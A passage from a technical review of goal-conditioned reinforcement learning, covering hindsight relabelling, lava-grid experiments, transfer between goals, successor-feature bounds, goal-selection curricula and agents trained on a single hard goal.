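Later papers repeat parts of these experiments, though none of those below repeats the pretraining on lava. The closest in setting is *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents to fetch objects in a 10 by 10 grid. The grid holds ten objects, which differ in shade, size, colour and type, and picking up a wrong one ends the episode. Over five seeds, plain deep Q-learning again stayed close to random behaviour, with about 10 per cent success after 5 million steps. When a program correctly relabelled their failures, agents soon picked up the right object 40 per cent of the time.

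This confirms that relabelling in words can make deep Q-learning work where it otherwise fails, but the test is easier than the lava one. Every object is the target of some command, so a failed attempt at one desired goal usually achieves another.

Cideron and colleagues also relabelled episodes with descriptions in which each of the four attributes had a fixed chance of being wrong. When that chance was 50 per cent, only about 6 per cent of the descriptions were entirely correct, yet agents still performed 80 per cent as well as those with perfect descriptions, so a partly true description evidently keeps much of its value. In the microwave task of Xu and colleagues, by contrast, shuffling whole instructions among groups of attempts eliminated all success. The difference may be that a description with one or two wrong words is still partly true of the object, while a shuffled instruction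 is often unrelated to what the robot did.

Xu and colleagues ran several of the controls that the lava experiments lack. On sets of altered tasks for a simulated robot arm, relabelling took 6 updates to match the best result of plain group relative policy optimisation, which took about 30. The researchers then tried to get the same gain without new goals by paraphrasing the original instruction, having the vision-language model score attempts at that instruction, and assigning random rewards to groups that had none. Each change helped only slightly. Training several times on the same attempts didn't consistently help either. In this setting, the gain therefore came from pairing what the robot did with an instruction that fits it, and not merely from more varied wording, more rewards or more updates. This makes it more plausible that the knowledgeable teacher's descriptions of lava also helped,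 although a large pretrained robot model has already had much more training on language than an agent that starts from nothing.

### Which outcomes are worth relabelling

The knowledgeable teacher describes everything, and the optimistic teacher only what the designers want. Later methods mostly select outcomes by other criteria.

Several methods leave out outcomes that required no effort. *Filtered-HER*, the method in *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (2019), deletes a relabelled example if the agent had achieved the substitute goal before it acted. If a box never moved, for example, the agent shouldn't get credit for the box's position. *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) relabels an episode only if the robot interacted with an object. Xu and colleagues found that their robot learned more slowly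 when the labelling model could no longer answer "Nothing", because idle attempts then counted as successes at some task. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that the description "Reach no object" didn't improve performance in their three-dimensional game.

Other methods prioritise outcomes close to the desired ones. *Hindsight Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2019) warns that a policy trained on distant substitute goals may not generalise to the original goals. In its example, a robot arm should lift an object but at first hardly ever grasps it, so nearly all the outcomes lie on the table. The method therefore picks the achieved goals nearest to the original ones and, once some fall within the original range, tries to cover that range evenly. In *Competitive Experience Replay*, Liu, Trott and colleagues (2019) point to the same weakness, writing that relabelling assumes "learning from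 arbitrary goals will generalize to the actual task goals". They therefore make a second agent compete with the first so that the first explores more widely.

The lava result shows that how close two tasks are can't depend only on whether both are desired. "Reach red lava" is undesired, but it's close to "Reach red goal" in both its wording and the movements it needs. A table top and a point in the air are both acceptable places for an object, but lifting the object into the air requires a grip that an agent doesn't learn by pushing it around the table.

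Another option is to relabel less as the agent improves. Xu and colleagues relabelled only groups with an average reward below 0.8, which worked better than relabelling every group or a random 70 per cent. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 or 0.1 made the results worse, which suggests that failures remain useful even after the agent has begun to succeed.

For language-model agents, the filters mostly check whether a new request is true of the episode. Ding accepts a request only if the agent's observations support all its factual claims and two separate language models are each sufficiently confident that the episode fulfils it. These checks don't test whether anyone would want the agent to fulfil the request, so an accurate description of a harmful action would pass unless the designers added a separate check.

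*Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) takes a more general approach, using inverse reinforcement learning to infer the task for which an episode would have been good behaviour. Ordinary relabelling is the special case in which missing the goal at the last step carries an infinite penalty, so the only task that fits is reaching the state where the agent ended up. With other rewards, an episode can fit several tasks to different degrees. In *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026), Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares instead let designers specify which variables matter, so that one final state can count as success for many goals. A robot could get credit for placing a cup correctly whatever the position of its elbow.

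Some recent agents learn about every goal from every step instead of choosing which goals to learn about. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) do this in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* with a network that outputs values for all goals together. They tested it in Craftax, a survival game for which they defined 512 goals, from collecting wood to standing next to the final enemy. The network learned more than methods that update on one goal at a time, especially about hard goals, but it often did worse on easy ones. Matthews and colleagues suggest this is because it has to divide its capacity among all the goals. Pairing it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network solved the problem.

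Four of the 512 goals are to stand next to lava, one for each side. After a billion steps, the combined agent achieved these on 34 to 38 per cent of attempts, compared with 7 per cent for holding exactly three pieces of coal. Matthews and colleagues don't class any goals as undesired, and their agent got best at the easiest goals. They didn't train a version without the lava goals, so we can't tell whether those goals helped or hindered the agent in learning the others.

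In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) likewise trained agents that valued no goal above another. One of their test environments is a grid with a cliff, where the usual reward includes a penalty of 100 for falling. Their agents did not receive this penalty and fell more often early in training than ordinary agents did, but they reached the best route slightly sooner. A fall returns the agent to the start, so when the start is the goal, stepping off the cliff can be the quickest way to reach it.

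### Learning from unsafe outcomes without practising them

An agent can also learn from an unsafe outcome without treating it as a goal. *CLAMGen* (2021) trains a robot arm to move around obstacles, and early attempts often end in a collision. The method cuts these episodes off just before the collision and stores each one as a success at reaching the last safe position. It also stores the movement in reverse, as an example of how to back away from an obstacle. In the lava grid, the equivalent would be to relabel a walk into red lava so that its goal is the plain tile the agent stood on one step earlier. The agent would still practise steering, but not the final step into the lava.

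*Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* (Li and Zitnik, 2025) keeps unsafe behavior in the training data and labels it as a violation. The model receives a goal, a list of regions to avoid, and a marker that is 1 if the episode stays out of those regions and 0 if it enters one. Each recorded episode goes into the training data twice, once with a list of regions it missed and the marker 1, and once with a list of regions it passed through and the marker 0. The movements in both copies are identical, so the model has to learn how they relate to the regions. When the trained model is used, the marker is always set to 1, the value for staying out of the listed regions.

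This goes further than the discouraging teacher in the lava grid, which stores a walk into lava as a failure to reach a goal. That failure gets a reward of 0, the same as a walk that ran out of time, so the agent has no reason to prefer running out of time to walking into lava.

Li and Zitnik trained their model only on random movements of a simulated arm, then tested it on reaching a point while keeping out of a box. With the largest boxes used in training, the arm reached its target in 99 per cent of trials and spent about 5 per cent of its steps inside the box. A competing method, which learned from explicit penalties, reached the target slightly less often but spent only about 1 per cent of its steps in the box. When the box was one and a half times as wide, Li and Zitnik's model still reached every target but spent 41 per cent of its steps inside the box. The competing method, retrained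 for the larger box, spent 46 per cent of its steps there.

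## What carries over from one goal to another

Agents in the lava grid were quicker to learn to reach goal tiles after they had practised reaching lava. The practice could have helped by teaching them to see and steer, or by teaching them words such as "red" that both kinds of command share. Experiments with other agents distinguish these explanations better, and a few mathematical results show how much practice on one goal can help an agent with another.

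### Seeing and steering

The agent's network is designed in a way that makes it easy to reuse skills across goals. In the network that Chan and colleagues used for the lava grid, the command only strengthens or weakens 64 feature maps, each of which can mark where a pattern occurs. The same layers then turn these maps into a value for each move, whatever the command.

Suppose one map marks red tiles, another marks lava and a third marks goal tiles, although real networks seldom divide their work so neatly. "Reach red lava" amplifies the first two maps, and the later layers must find the move that leads to the tile marked on both. "Reach red goal" amplifies the first and third maps, but the later layers do the same job, so practice with either command improves them for both. An agent that starts from scratch has to learn the maps, the words and how to choose moves all at once, with few successes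 to learn from.

Skill at seeing and steering can also carry over without any words. *NitroGen* (2026) describes a model that takes in the image on a game screen and outputs a player's actions. It learned by imitating 40,000 hours of recorded play from more than 1,000 games. On games outside that collection, it succeeded up to 52 per cent more often than models trained from scratch. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20 to about 30 per cent.

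Some developers now design practice around skills that different games share. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent receives a description of a skill, such as avoiding moving obstacles or aiming at a moving target, and builds playable games that exercise it, along with instructions and programs that check for success. This approach depends on skills from one game being useful in others.

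### Sentences and arbitrary codes

The simplest alternative to giving an agent goals as sentences is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 whose position identifies the command. "Go to the green torch" might be number 17 and "Go to the green pillar" number 41. Hutsebaut-Buysse, Mets and Latré (2020), in *Pre-trained Word Embeddings for Goal-conditional Transfer Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all such codes are equally far apart, so the distance between two of them has no meaning.

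A network turns a one-hot code x into a goal vector v by multiplying it by a table of weights:

v = W x

Since x has a single 1, multiplying it by W selects one column of W. When the agent practises command 17, training changes column 17 but not column 41. Anything the agent learns about the word "green" stays in column 17. Both commands still use the same layers for seeing and steering, but the agent has to learn what to look for separately for each command. If a command never came up in training, its column still holds its initial random numbers.

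A recurrent encoder processes "green" with the same weights in every sentence, so practice with the green torch also prepares the agent for the green pillar. Chan and colleagues compared one-hot codes with their two sentence encoders in the three-dimensional game. They trained all the agents with relabelling and ran each version twice.

| Goal encoding | One object, practised commands | Two objects, practised commands | Two objects, new commands |
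|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot code | 80% | 24% | Not possible |
| Recurrent encoder | 80% | 97% | 83% |
| Encoder trained beforehand on text | 80% | 88% | 62% |

The one-hot code did no harm with single objects, probably because there were only 56 commands to practise and each came up often. A two-object command joins two of these with "and", as in "Go to the red torch and Go to the pillar". The 56 commands can form up to 3,080 ordered pairs, and far more than 56 remained after Chan and colleagues excluded ambiguous pairs and phrases such as "the largest object". An agent with one-hot codes has to learn each pair as a new goal, while an agent with a sentence encoder can reuse what it knows about the words.

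The new commands combined familiar words in pairs that the agent had not practised. The agent with the recurrent encoder succeeded on these 83 per cent of the time, so it evidently had not just memorised the pairs. It also needed relabelling to give it successes to learn from. Without relabelling, deep Q-learning with the same encoder succeeded only about 12 per cent of the time on the practised pairs.

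The one advantage of the encoder trained on text was that it let the agent follow commands containing words from outside the agent's training. When Chan and colleagues replaced a word in the single-object commands with a synonym, such as "crimson" for "red" or "beacon" for "torch", the agent still succeeded 66 per cent of the time. An encoder trained only on the game has no information about what "crimson" means.

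The agents in the lava experiment had a recurrent encoder, so they could reuse what they learned about words, as well as steering, from one goal to another. Repeating the experiment with one-hot codes instead of worded goals would show how much the words mattered. If agents with lava practice still learned faster, the benefit would have to come from what they had learned about seeing and steering.

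### What to look for and how to get there

Knowing what a command means can help an agent in places where the route it practised is no use. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) used simulated houses with 76 layouts and commands such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed". One model learned to imitate the best action in each situation. A second model learned a reward function from demonstrations, so that it could detect when the agent had done what the command asked. A planning algorithm then computed the best behaviour under that reward.

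| Success rate | Practised tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates actions | 40% | 20% | 9% |
| Learns a reward, then plans | 67% | 52% | 36% |

A fruit bowl looks much the same in every kitchen, but the route to it differs from house to house. The second model only has to recognise the bowl, while the first also has to predict the route.

The planning algorithm knew the exact layout of each house. When Fu and colleagues replaced it with deep Q-learning, which had to find the way by trial and error, success in new houses fell to 8 per cent. The agent rarely came across the reward. Understanding a command is therefore not much use to an agent that can't find what the command names. The same would be true of a lava agent that had learned the colours perfectly but had to find a goal tile at the end of a long maze.

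### From near goals to far ones

So far, practice has helped with goals of roughly similar difficulty. The original worry was about goals much harder than those an agent reaches by accident, and a goal is often hard because it is far away. Myers and colleagues study whether an agent that has mastered every near goal can reach far ones without further training.

They write d(s, g) for the distance from state s to goal g under the best possible policy. This distance obeys the triangle inequality:

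d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The best route through some state w can't be shorter than the best route overall. If w lies on a best route, the two are equally long and w is a useful waypoint. Myers and colleagues then define two properties.

- **Planning invariance.** A policy has this property if it chooses the same action when aiming for the goal as when aiming for a waypoint w that a planner has picked on the way there, so π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).
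- **Horizon generalisation.** A policy has this property if acting optimally for every pair of states closer than some distance c is enough to guarantee that it acts optimally for every pair, however far apart.

Their main theorem concerns policies that always choose the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal, where the distance obeys the triangle inequality. Such a policy can be planning invariant if it breaks ties between equally good actions in the right way. If it is planning invariant and acts optimally for all near pairs, it acts optimally for all pairs.

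A maze with seven open squares shows how the proof works:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| wall | wall | D |
| G | F | E |

There are 42 ways to choose a start and a different goal. Suppose the agent has practised only the 12 pairs of neighbouring squares, such as A to B or D to C, and always makes the correct move for them. Now it stands on A and receives the goal C, two steps away. B is a waypoint, so a planning-invariant agent does what it would do for B and moves right. C is next to B, so the agent already knows the move from there. The same reasoning covers every pair that is two steps apart.

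The agent can now use two-step goals as waypoints to reach goals four steps away. On the way from A to E, it acts as if it were aiming for C, which it already knows how to reach. One more doubling extends its range to eight steps, and the longest route in this maze, from A to G, is only six. Practice on 12 start-goal pairs is therefore enough for the agent to handle all 42.

An agent without planning invariance can make every neighbouring move correctly and still fail to reach more distant goals. For example, a network that has learned to "move towards the goal's coordinates" would be right for all 12 practised pairs. But G lies directly below A, with a wall between them, so on the way from A to G the network would push down against the wall forever. Myers and colleagues prove this in general by constructing policies that are perfect up to some distance and wrong one step beyond it.

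The theorem also requires near-perfect coverage. If the agent never practises the step from D to E, it has no reliable way to get from the top of the maze to the bottom, however well it knows both halves. A policy that moves at random trivially satisfies planning invariance because it behaves the same way whatever the goal, but it fails at near goals and so has no success to extend to distant ones.

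In practice, agents make mistakes, and the mistakes add up. Myers and colleagues therefore measure η, the fraction of its success rate that an agent keeps each time the distance to the goal doubles. In a simulated maze, η was about 0.8 for a network whose structure enforces the triangle inequality and about 0.5 for networks that use the ordinary distance between two learned vectors. If these rates held for three doublings, an agent that always reaches near goals would reach goals eight times as far away about 51 per cent of the time with the first type of network and about 12.5 per cent with the second.

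A simpler test used a table of distances instead of a network. The researchers recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each, and only 14 per cent of all pairs of start and goal appeared together in any of the walks. They used the walks to estimate the distances between squares, then corrected the estimates by repeatedly checking whether a route through a third square was shorter. With the corrected distances, the agent did almost as well on far goals as on near ones, whereas with the original estimates it did worse as the distance grew.

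In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals at most 10 metres away and was tested on farther ones. Some methods still succeeded part of the time at greater distances, but none generalised perfectly. In a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid, the network built around the triangle inequality again kept more of its success than a standard one.

The lava grid doesn't quite fit the theorem. Stepping on lava ends the episode, so a lava tile can never be a waypoint on the way to a goal tile. The plain tiles could be waypoints, but the language has no command for reaching them. The lava commands therefore can't form a chain of increasingly distant goals, as the maze squares do. Walking into lava does give the agent practice at crossing the plain tiles in between. Myers and colleagues leave agents that take commands in language to future research.

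### A guarantee for reusing old policies

An agent can also keep its policies for old goals and choose among them when it gets a new one. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) derives the minimum performance this guarantees before the agent has practiced the new goal. The result assumes that only the reward changes and that the environment responds to actions as before.

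They describe each step by a list of features φ, which record events such as stepping on red lava. A list of weights w gives the value of each event, and the reward is the two lists multiplied together:

r = φ · w

For each old policy π, the agent learns the successor features ψ. These are the total amounts of each feature that it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards, with later amounts discounted. The value of the policy for any task then follows at once:

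Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

This split is useful because desirability appears only in w. The successor features ψ record which events a policy leads to, so the agent doesn't have to relearn ψ if the designers change their minds about how desirable those events are.

When a new task i arrives, the agent computes the value of every old policy under the new weights. In each state it takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. They prove that, if the values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well on the new task as the best of the old ones. They also limit how far it can fall short of the best possible policy. If the old policies were optimal for their own tasks, then

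loss ≤ 2 / (1 − γ) · (φ_max · min ‖w_i − w_j‖ + ε)

The loss is the difference in value between the best policy for the new task and the one the agent puts together. φ_max is the largest size the feature list can have, ε is the largest error in the estimated values, and γ is the discount factor. The minimum is over the old tasks j, so only the old task whose weights are closest to the new ones counts.

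For the lava grid, take six features, one for stepping on each colour of lava and one for each colour of goal tile. "Reach red lava" puts a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the rest. "Reach red goal" puts its 1 on the fourth. The distance between the two lists is √2, and φ_max is 1. With γ = 0.98 and no errors in the estimates, the formula gives

loss ≤ 2 / 0.02 · √2 ≈ 141

But the total reward in this task lies between 0 and 1, so the loss could never exceed 1 anyway. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at any discount factor, because its right-hand side is never smaller than 2√2. At γ = 0.98, it would guarantee even a loss below 1 only if the weights differed by less than 0.01.

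*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to rewards that the features can't express exactly. Its bound depends on the largest difference between two tasks' rewards at any single step. For these two commands that difference is 1, so the bound is 100, which is still far too large to be informative.

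The grid example shows why a guarantee is impossible here. Suppose the agent has perfect policies for reaching lava of all three colours and now has to reach the red goal tile. From most places, every old policy ends in lava without touching that tile, so each is worth 0 for the new task, whichever move comes first. Only when the agent is next to the red goal tile does a move have value, because stepping onto the tile is worth 1. The combined policy therefore takes the last step correctly but has no preference between moves before that. It is proven to do at least as well as the lava policies, but they score close to zero on the new task.

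Chan and colleagues' agents gained far more from lava than this bound suggests. They kept training a network whose parts work for both kinds of tile, rather than reusing whole lava policies unchanged. The bound covers only performance before any new training, so learning afterwards can still be much faster even when the bound is poor.

The same policies for reaching lava are more helpful if the new task is to avoid red lava, so that reaching it has a weight of −1. If the policy for red lava would arrive k steps after the agent's next move, that move is worth −γᵏ, which is closer to zero when k is larger. An agent that uses this policy's values will therefore choose the move that takes it farthest from the lava.

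Barreto and colleagues tested their method on a similar change of values. An agent moved through four rooms and collected objects of three classes on its way to a goal. In each of 250 successive tasks, the researchers drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for every class, so an object worth collecting in one task could be worth avoiding in the next. Their method's average return was more than double that of another method for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

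In a second test, a simulated arm with two joints had to reach 12 target positions but trained on only four of them. While it practised one target, it also got better at all the others, including the eight outside training. The features measured how far the arm was from each target, so a policy for one target earned a fair amount of reward on a neighbouring one. In the lava grid, by contrast, stopping one tile short of the goal earns nothing, which is largely why the lava policies are worth so little there.

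### Recent agents in unfamiliar games

Current agents combine shared steering with a much wider knowledge of words. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional games by viewing the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a language model that also takes images. Its developers trained it mainly on recordings of people playing, paired with instructions, and then with reinforcement learning. In some of the recordings, people played freely and described their actions afterwards, which is a human version of hindsight relabelling.

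The developers measured SIMA 2's success rate in two games that they had excluded from training. One was Minecraft, where they tested 50 categories of mining, crafting and combat tasks. The earlier agent, SIMA 1, had learned what its instructions meant only from annotated gameplay, and it completed tasks in two categories, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26, including collecting coal and fighting skeletons.

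The internet is full of material about Minecraft, so the language model could have supplied much of the information SIMA 2 needed. The other game, ASKA, is a Viking survival game released only in June 2024. SIMA 2 outperformed SIMA 1 there too, by more than 10 percentage points. SIMA 1 could do little in ASKA beyond opening the map or picking up something right beside it. It struggled to recognise a campfire when told to find one, although it had encountered campfires in training.

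Extensive knowledge of language was not enough either. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0 per cent. Most of SIMA 2's advantage seems to come from combining knowledge of language with gameplay training. But the two SIMA agents also differ in their training data and methods, so we can't tell from comparing them exactly how much each part contributed.

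These tests use familiar kinds of task in unfamiliar worlds. *SIMA 2* also gives examples of the agent following unfamiliar and more complicated instructions. The agent went to the red house when told to find the one "colored like a ripe tomato". It followed commands in French and Chinese, although all its gameplay training was in English, and it followed a route with several steps through a building. The paper gives no success rates for such commands, so it's hard to know how reliable this ability is.

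Combat remained one of the agent's weaker areas, even in games it had trained on. In one of them, hunting a deer requires crouching, approaching from downwind and striking quickly, plus split-second reactions if the deer runs. An agent can understand "hunt a deer" and still be too slow to do it. Better language understanding makes it easier for the agent to reuse movements it has already learned, but doesn't teach it new ones.

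### When nothing carries over

Practising some goals doesn't help an agent follow a new command unless it can connect the two. In *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, Myers, He and colleagues (2023) trained a robot on 7,000 demonstrations with written instructions and 47,000 without. They used the final image of each unlabelled demonstration as its goal, so the robot could learn from those too. They then tested the robot on 15 new instructions, such as "put the knife on the purple cloth".

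A robot that learned only from the labelled demonstrations failed at all 15 instructions. So did one that also used the unlabelled demonstrations but represented goal images with a fixed encoder, which training couldn't align with the sentences. This robot had many additional demonstrations, but it couldn't use what it had learned from them when given a command. The best method trained the sentence and image encoders to give similar vectors to a sentence and to the change it describes between the first and last images. It did much better than every alternative on eight of the 15 instructions and about as well as the next best on the rest.

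The agent may also never have needed the command during practice. If the only thing of interest in a grid were a single lava tile, an agent could learn to walk to it without connecting "red" or "lava" with anything. It would bring some ability to steer to the next task, but no understanding of the words. Even the steering might be useless if the next task needed new movements, such as gripping instead of pushing, or if the new environment responded differently to the old actions. Barreto and colleagues assume for their results that the environment's responses don't change.

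Practice on earlier goals can even be worse than no practice. Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues placed an agent in the corridor of a simulated apartment with a bathroom, a kitchen and a bedroom. The agent had already learned to find the shower, toilet, bed and toaster, and now had to find the bathtub. They gave it a fresh network, but in a fifth of its exploratory moves it took the action its old policy would have chosen for one of the old goals.

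When the agent was learning to find the bathtub, copying the moves for the shower helped most, and copying those for the toilet helped nearly as much. With the moves for the bed or the toaster, it learned more slowly than it did without any old policy, because they kept taking it to the wrong room. These are preliminary results from three runs. Hutsebaut-Buysse and colleagues suggest choosing the old goal whose name is closest to the new one in a model of word meanings, and "shower" was closest to "bathtub". That works in an apartment because things that people mention together are often in the same room. In a lava grid with randomly placed tiles, knowing how to reach the "red lava" doesn't help the agent find the "red goal", even though the names are just as closely related.

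## Whether easier goals have to be set on purpose

An agent that has practised some goals can often learn others faster, so designers might set it easier goals before a hard one, and researchers have developed many ways to choose them. Yet *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) describes training simulated robots on tasks that random behaviour never completed, with the hard goal set in every episode. If easier goals are unnecessary, designers can avoid some of the risk that the agent will master only undesirable tasks, because each extra goal is something else it might master.

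### One target or many

In their main experiments with the simulated robot arm, Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the target position from episode to episode. They then repeated the three tasks with a fixed target. Relabelling still helped a great deal, but the arm learned more slowly than it had with varied targets. They advise training on many goals even when only one matters.

This comparison tests variety more than ease, since the varied targets came from the same range of positions throughout training. The lifting task comes closer to testing easy goals. Its targets were 10 to 45 centimetres above the table, and at first the researchers couldn't train an arm to reach them, even with relabelling. They then recorded one state in which the gripper already held the box and started half of the episodes from there, which solved the problem. Later they discovered that the arm could learn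 without this help if some of the targets were on the table.

Relabelling had presumably been turning failed lifts into successes at reaching points on the table, because the box usually ended up there. So the arm was already learning from table positions, but it also had to try to reach them. This may be because an arm aiming for a point on the table moves towards the box, handles it and occasionally grips it, whereas an arm aiming for a point in the air, which it has never reached, may do nothing useful.

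### Choosing goals by success rate

The simplest automatic rule is to set goals that the agent achieves some of the time, because it has little left to learn from goals it always achieves and gets no reward from goals it never achieves. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods that divide long tasks into parts, describes an influential version from 2018 called Goal GAN. The designers set a minimum and a maximum level of performance. One network generates goals, and a second learns to tell which goals fall within this range. As the agent improves, harder goals fall within the same range.

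*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) defines a goal's difficulty as one minus the success rate over the last few episodes an agent spends in an environment. The agent uses the earlier episodes to explore and adapt, so failures in them don't raise the goal's measured difficulty.

Åström and colleagues give a rule that is easy to work through. They divide the possible observations into cells and choose a cell with a probability proportional to

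w = 1 / (|p − p*| + 0.01)ⁿ

where p is the agent's success rate for goals in that cell, p* is the success rate that the designers are aiming for, and n controls how strongly the rule favours cells near p*. With p* = 0.5 and n = 1, a cell where the agent succeeds half the time has a weight of 100. A cell with 90 per cent success has a weight of about 2.4, and one with no successes has just under 2. They mix in some random goals so that the agent doesn't get stuck on a few cells.

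The rule works poorly when luck limits success. In Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Even a perfect policy reaches some squares with probability of only about p*, so the rule kept choosing those squares after the agent had nothing left to learn about them. The agent did worse than with random goals or goals chosen for novelty.

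Another approach is to choose goals by learning progress, which is how fast the success rate for a goal is changing. A slippery square whose success rate stays at 50 per cent shows no progress, so the agent would move on. If falls count as well as rises, the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. This could have helped in another of Åström and colleagues' tests, where a car had to build up momentum to climb a steep hill. Agents that chose their own goals reached the summit sooner than ordinary deep Q-learning did, but they didn't reliably keep the ability.

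Designers can also keep the goal fixed and change where the agent starts. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a recorded demonstration of the task and first starts the agent a few steps from the end. When the agent succeeds often enough, its starting point moves earlier in the demonstration, until it can do the whole task from the beginning. This requires an environment that can be reset to any recorded state, which is easy in a simulator but usually hard with a real robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues' recording of the gripped box is a simple version of this method, with one extra starting point.

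A second network can set the goals instead. *Discovering Temporal Structure* describes one that is meant to propose goals neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. It measures a goal's difficulty by the number of steps the agent takes to reach it.

All these rules measure difficulty or progress, not whether the goals are desirable. In the lava grid, a red lava tile that the agent reaches half the time is, by these rules, as good a training goal as a red goal tile that it reaches equally often.

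### Choosing goals on the way to a target

Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, add a measure of relevance. Their agent has one final target, g*, and before each episode it picks a training goal from the places it has already reached. It picks the goal g with the highest value of

α · [V(s₀, g) + β · σ(s₀, g)] + (1 − α) · [V(g, g*) + β · σ(g, g*)]

Here s₀ is the starting state. V is roughly minus the number of steps from one place to another, as estimated by several networks, and σ measures how much those networks disagree. The first bracket favours goals that the agent can reach but isn't yet sure of reaching. The second favours goals that seem close to the target, or whose distance from it is uncertain. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two brackets.

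Suppose the target is 100 steps from the start and the agent has reached three places so far. Leaving out the uncertainty terms, the formula ranks them as follows:

| Place | Steps from start | Steps to target | Value with α = 0.1 | Value with α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short way towards the target | 10 | 90 | −82 | −18 |
| Further towards the target | 40 | 60 | −58 | −42 |
| Away from the target | 40 | 140 | −130 | −50 |

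With α at 0.1, the agent heads for the place further towards the target. If it keeps failing to reach the goals it picks, the method raises α, and eventually the nearer place scores higher. If it nearly always succeeds, the method lowers α again. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that a success rate of about 50 per cent on the chosen goals worked best. After reaching a chosen goal, the agent moves at random for the rest of the episode, so it sometimes discovers places beyond that goal.

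*DISCOVER* learned hard tasks faster than every other way of choosing goals it was compared with, including setting the final target as the goal in every episode. Its advantage was clearest in mazes with more than three dimensions. Methods that ignore the target when choosing goals consistently failed there, even after 50 million steps, though they eventually succeeded in two dimensions. *DISCOVER* succeeded in up to six. The number of places to explore grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a maze with ten positions per dimension has 100 places in two dimensions and a million in six. An agent that keeps to the route towards its target can ignore most of them.

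A poorly chosen curriculum can also be worse than none. In the robot arm environment, an agent that always aimed for the final target did better than some agents that picked goals without considering it. Diaz-Bone and colleagues think those agents spent too much time in parts of the open space that were irrelevant to the target.

### The hard goal in every episode

Liu and colleagues tested an agent on three tasks with a simulated robot arm and on one maze task. They gave the agent an example of the state they wanted, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin, and set that state as its goal every time. The agent had no demonstrations, rewards or easier goals.

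To check how hard the tasks were, they first ran a policy that acts entirely at random.

| Task | Successes of random behaviour | Trained agent's first success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 0 in 600,000 episodes | After 3,197 episodes |
| Move a block to another bin | 0 in 600,000 episodes | After 9,329 episodes |
| Put a peg in a hole | 0 in 600,000 episodes | After 15,895 episodes |
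| Find the way through a spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 episodes | After 11,724 episodes |

The 600,000 random episodes for each arm task amount to 75 million steps. If random behaviour succeeded once in 200,000 episodes on average, that many episodes would include at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. The trained agents therefore can't have first succeeded by chance alone.

Liu and colleagues compared these agents with others that used the same learning method but practised a hand-picked mixture of easy, medium and hard goals. The agents that always aimed for the hard goal had considerably higher success rates on all four tasks.

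The learning method is contrastive reinforcement learning. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, ψ(s_f). Multiplying the two lists together gives a score:

φ(s, a) · ψ(s_f)

A high score means the agent is more likely than usual to visit s_f after taking action a in state s. Each training example pairs a state and action from the replay buffer with a state the agent visited later in the same episode. Training raises the score of this pair and lowers the scores of the same state and action paired with later states from unrelated examples. Meanwhile, the policy learns to choose actions that have a high score for the goal it receives.

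Liu and colleagues expected the method to fail when every command named the same unreached goal, because the scores for that goal should be meaningless until the agent has reached it and nothing in the method obviously encourages exploration. But the robot arms learned useful skills well before their first success. They first learned to move the hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up. Some of their behavior along the way looked more like play, as when one arm punched the lid so that it flipped over and another pushed the block far off in an apparently random direction.

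Different runs also produced different solutions. In the bin task, one agent pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the other bin, while another picked it up and set it down gently.

### Attempting a goal and learning from it

These agents attempted only one goal but learned from many, because the networks and the policy trained on states that they had actually reached. This is hindsight relabelling in another form, so it does not contradict the advice of Andrychowicz and colleagues. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly that its teams of agents act on a single command but train on the goals that they reached.

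Liu and colleagues varied the two choices separately.

| Goals the agent attempted | Goals the policy trained on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hard goal only | Many goals | Best |
| The hard goal only | The hard goal only | Worse |
| Easy, medium and hard goals | Many goals | Much worse than the best version |
| Easy, medium and hard goals | The hard goal only | Slightly better than training on many goals |

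The second version trained the policy on the hard goal alone, which made the agents worse. This would have helped if they had only specialised in one task, so learning from other goals is part of why the method works. That is probably because the agent's early experience contains reliable information about how to reach places it has been, but almost none about how to reach the hard goal.

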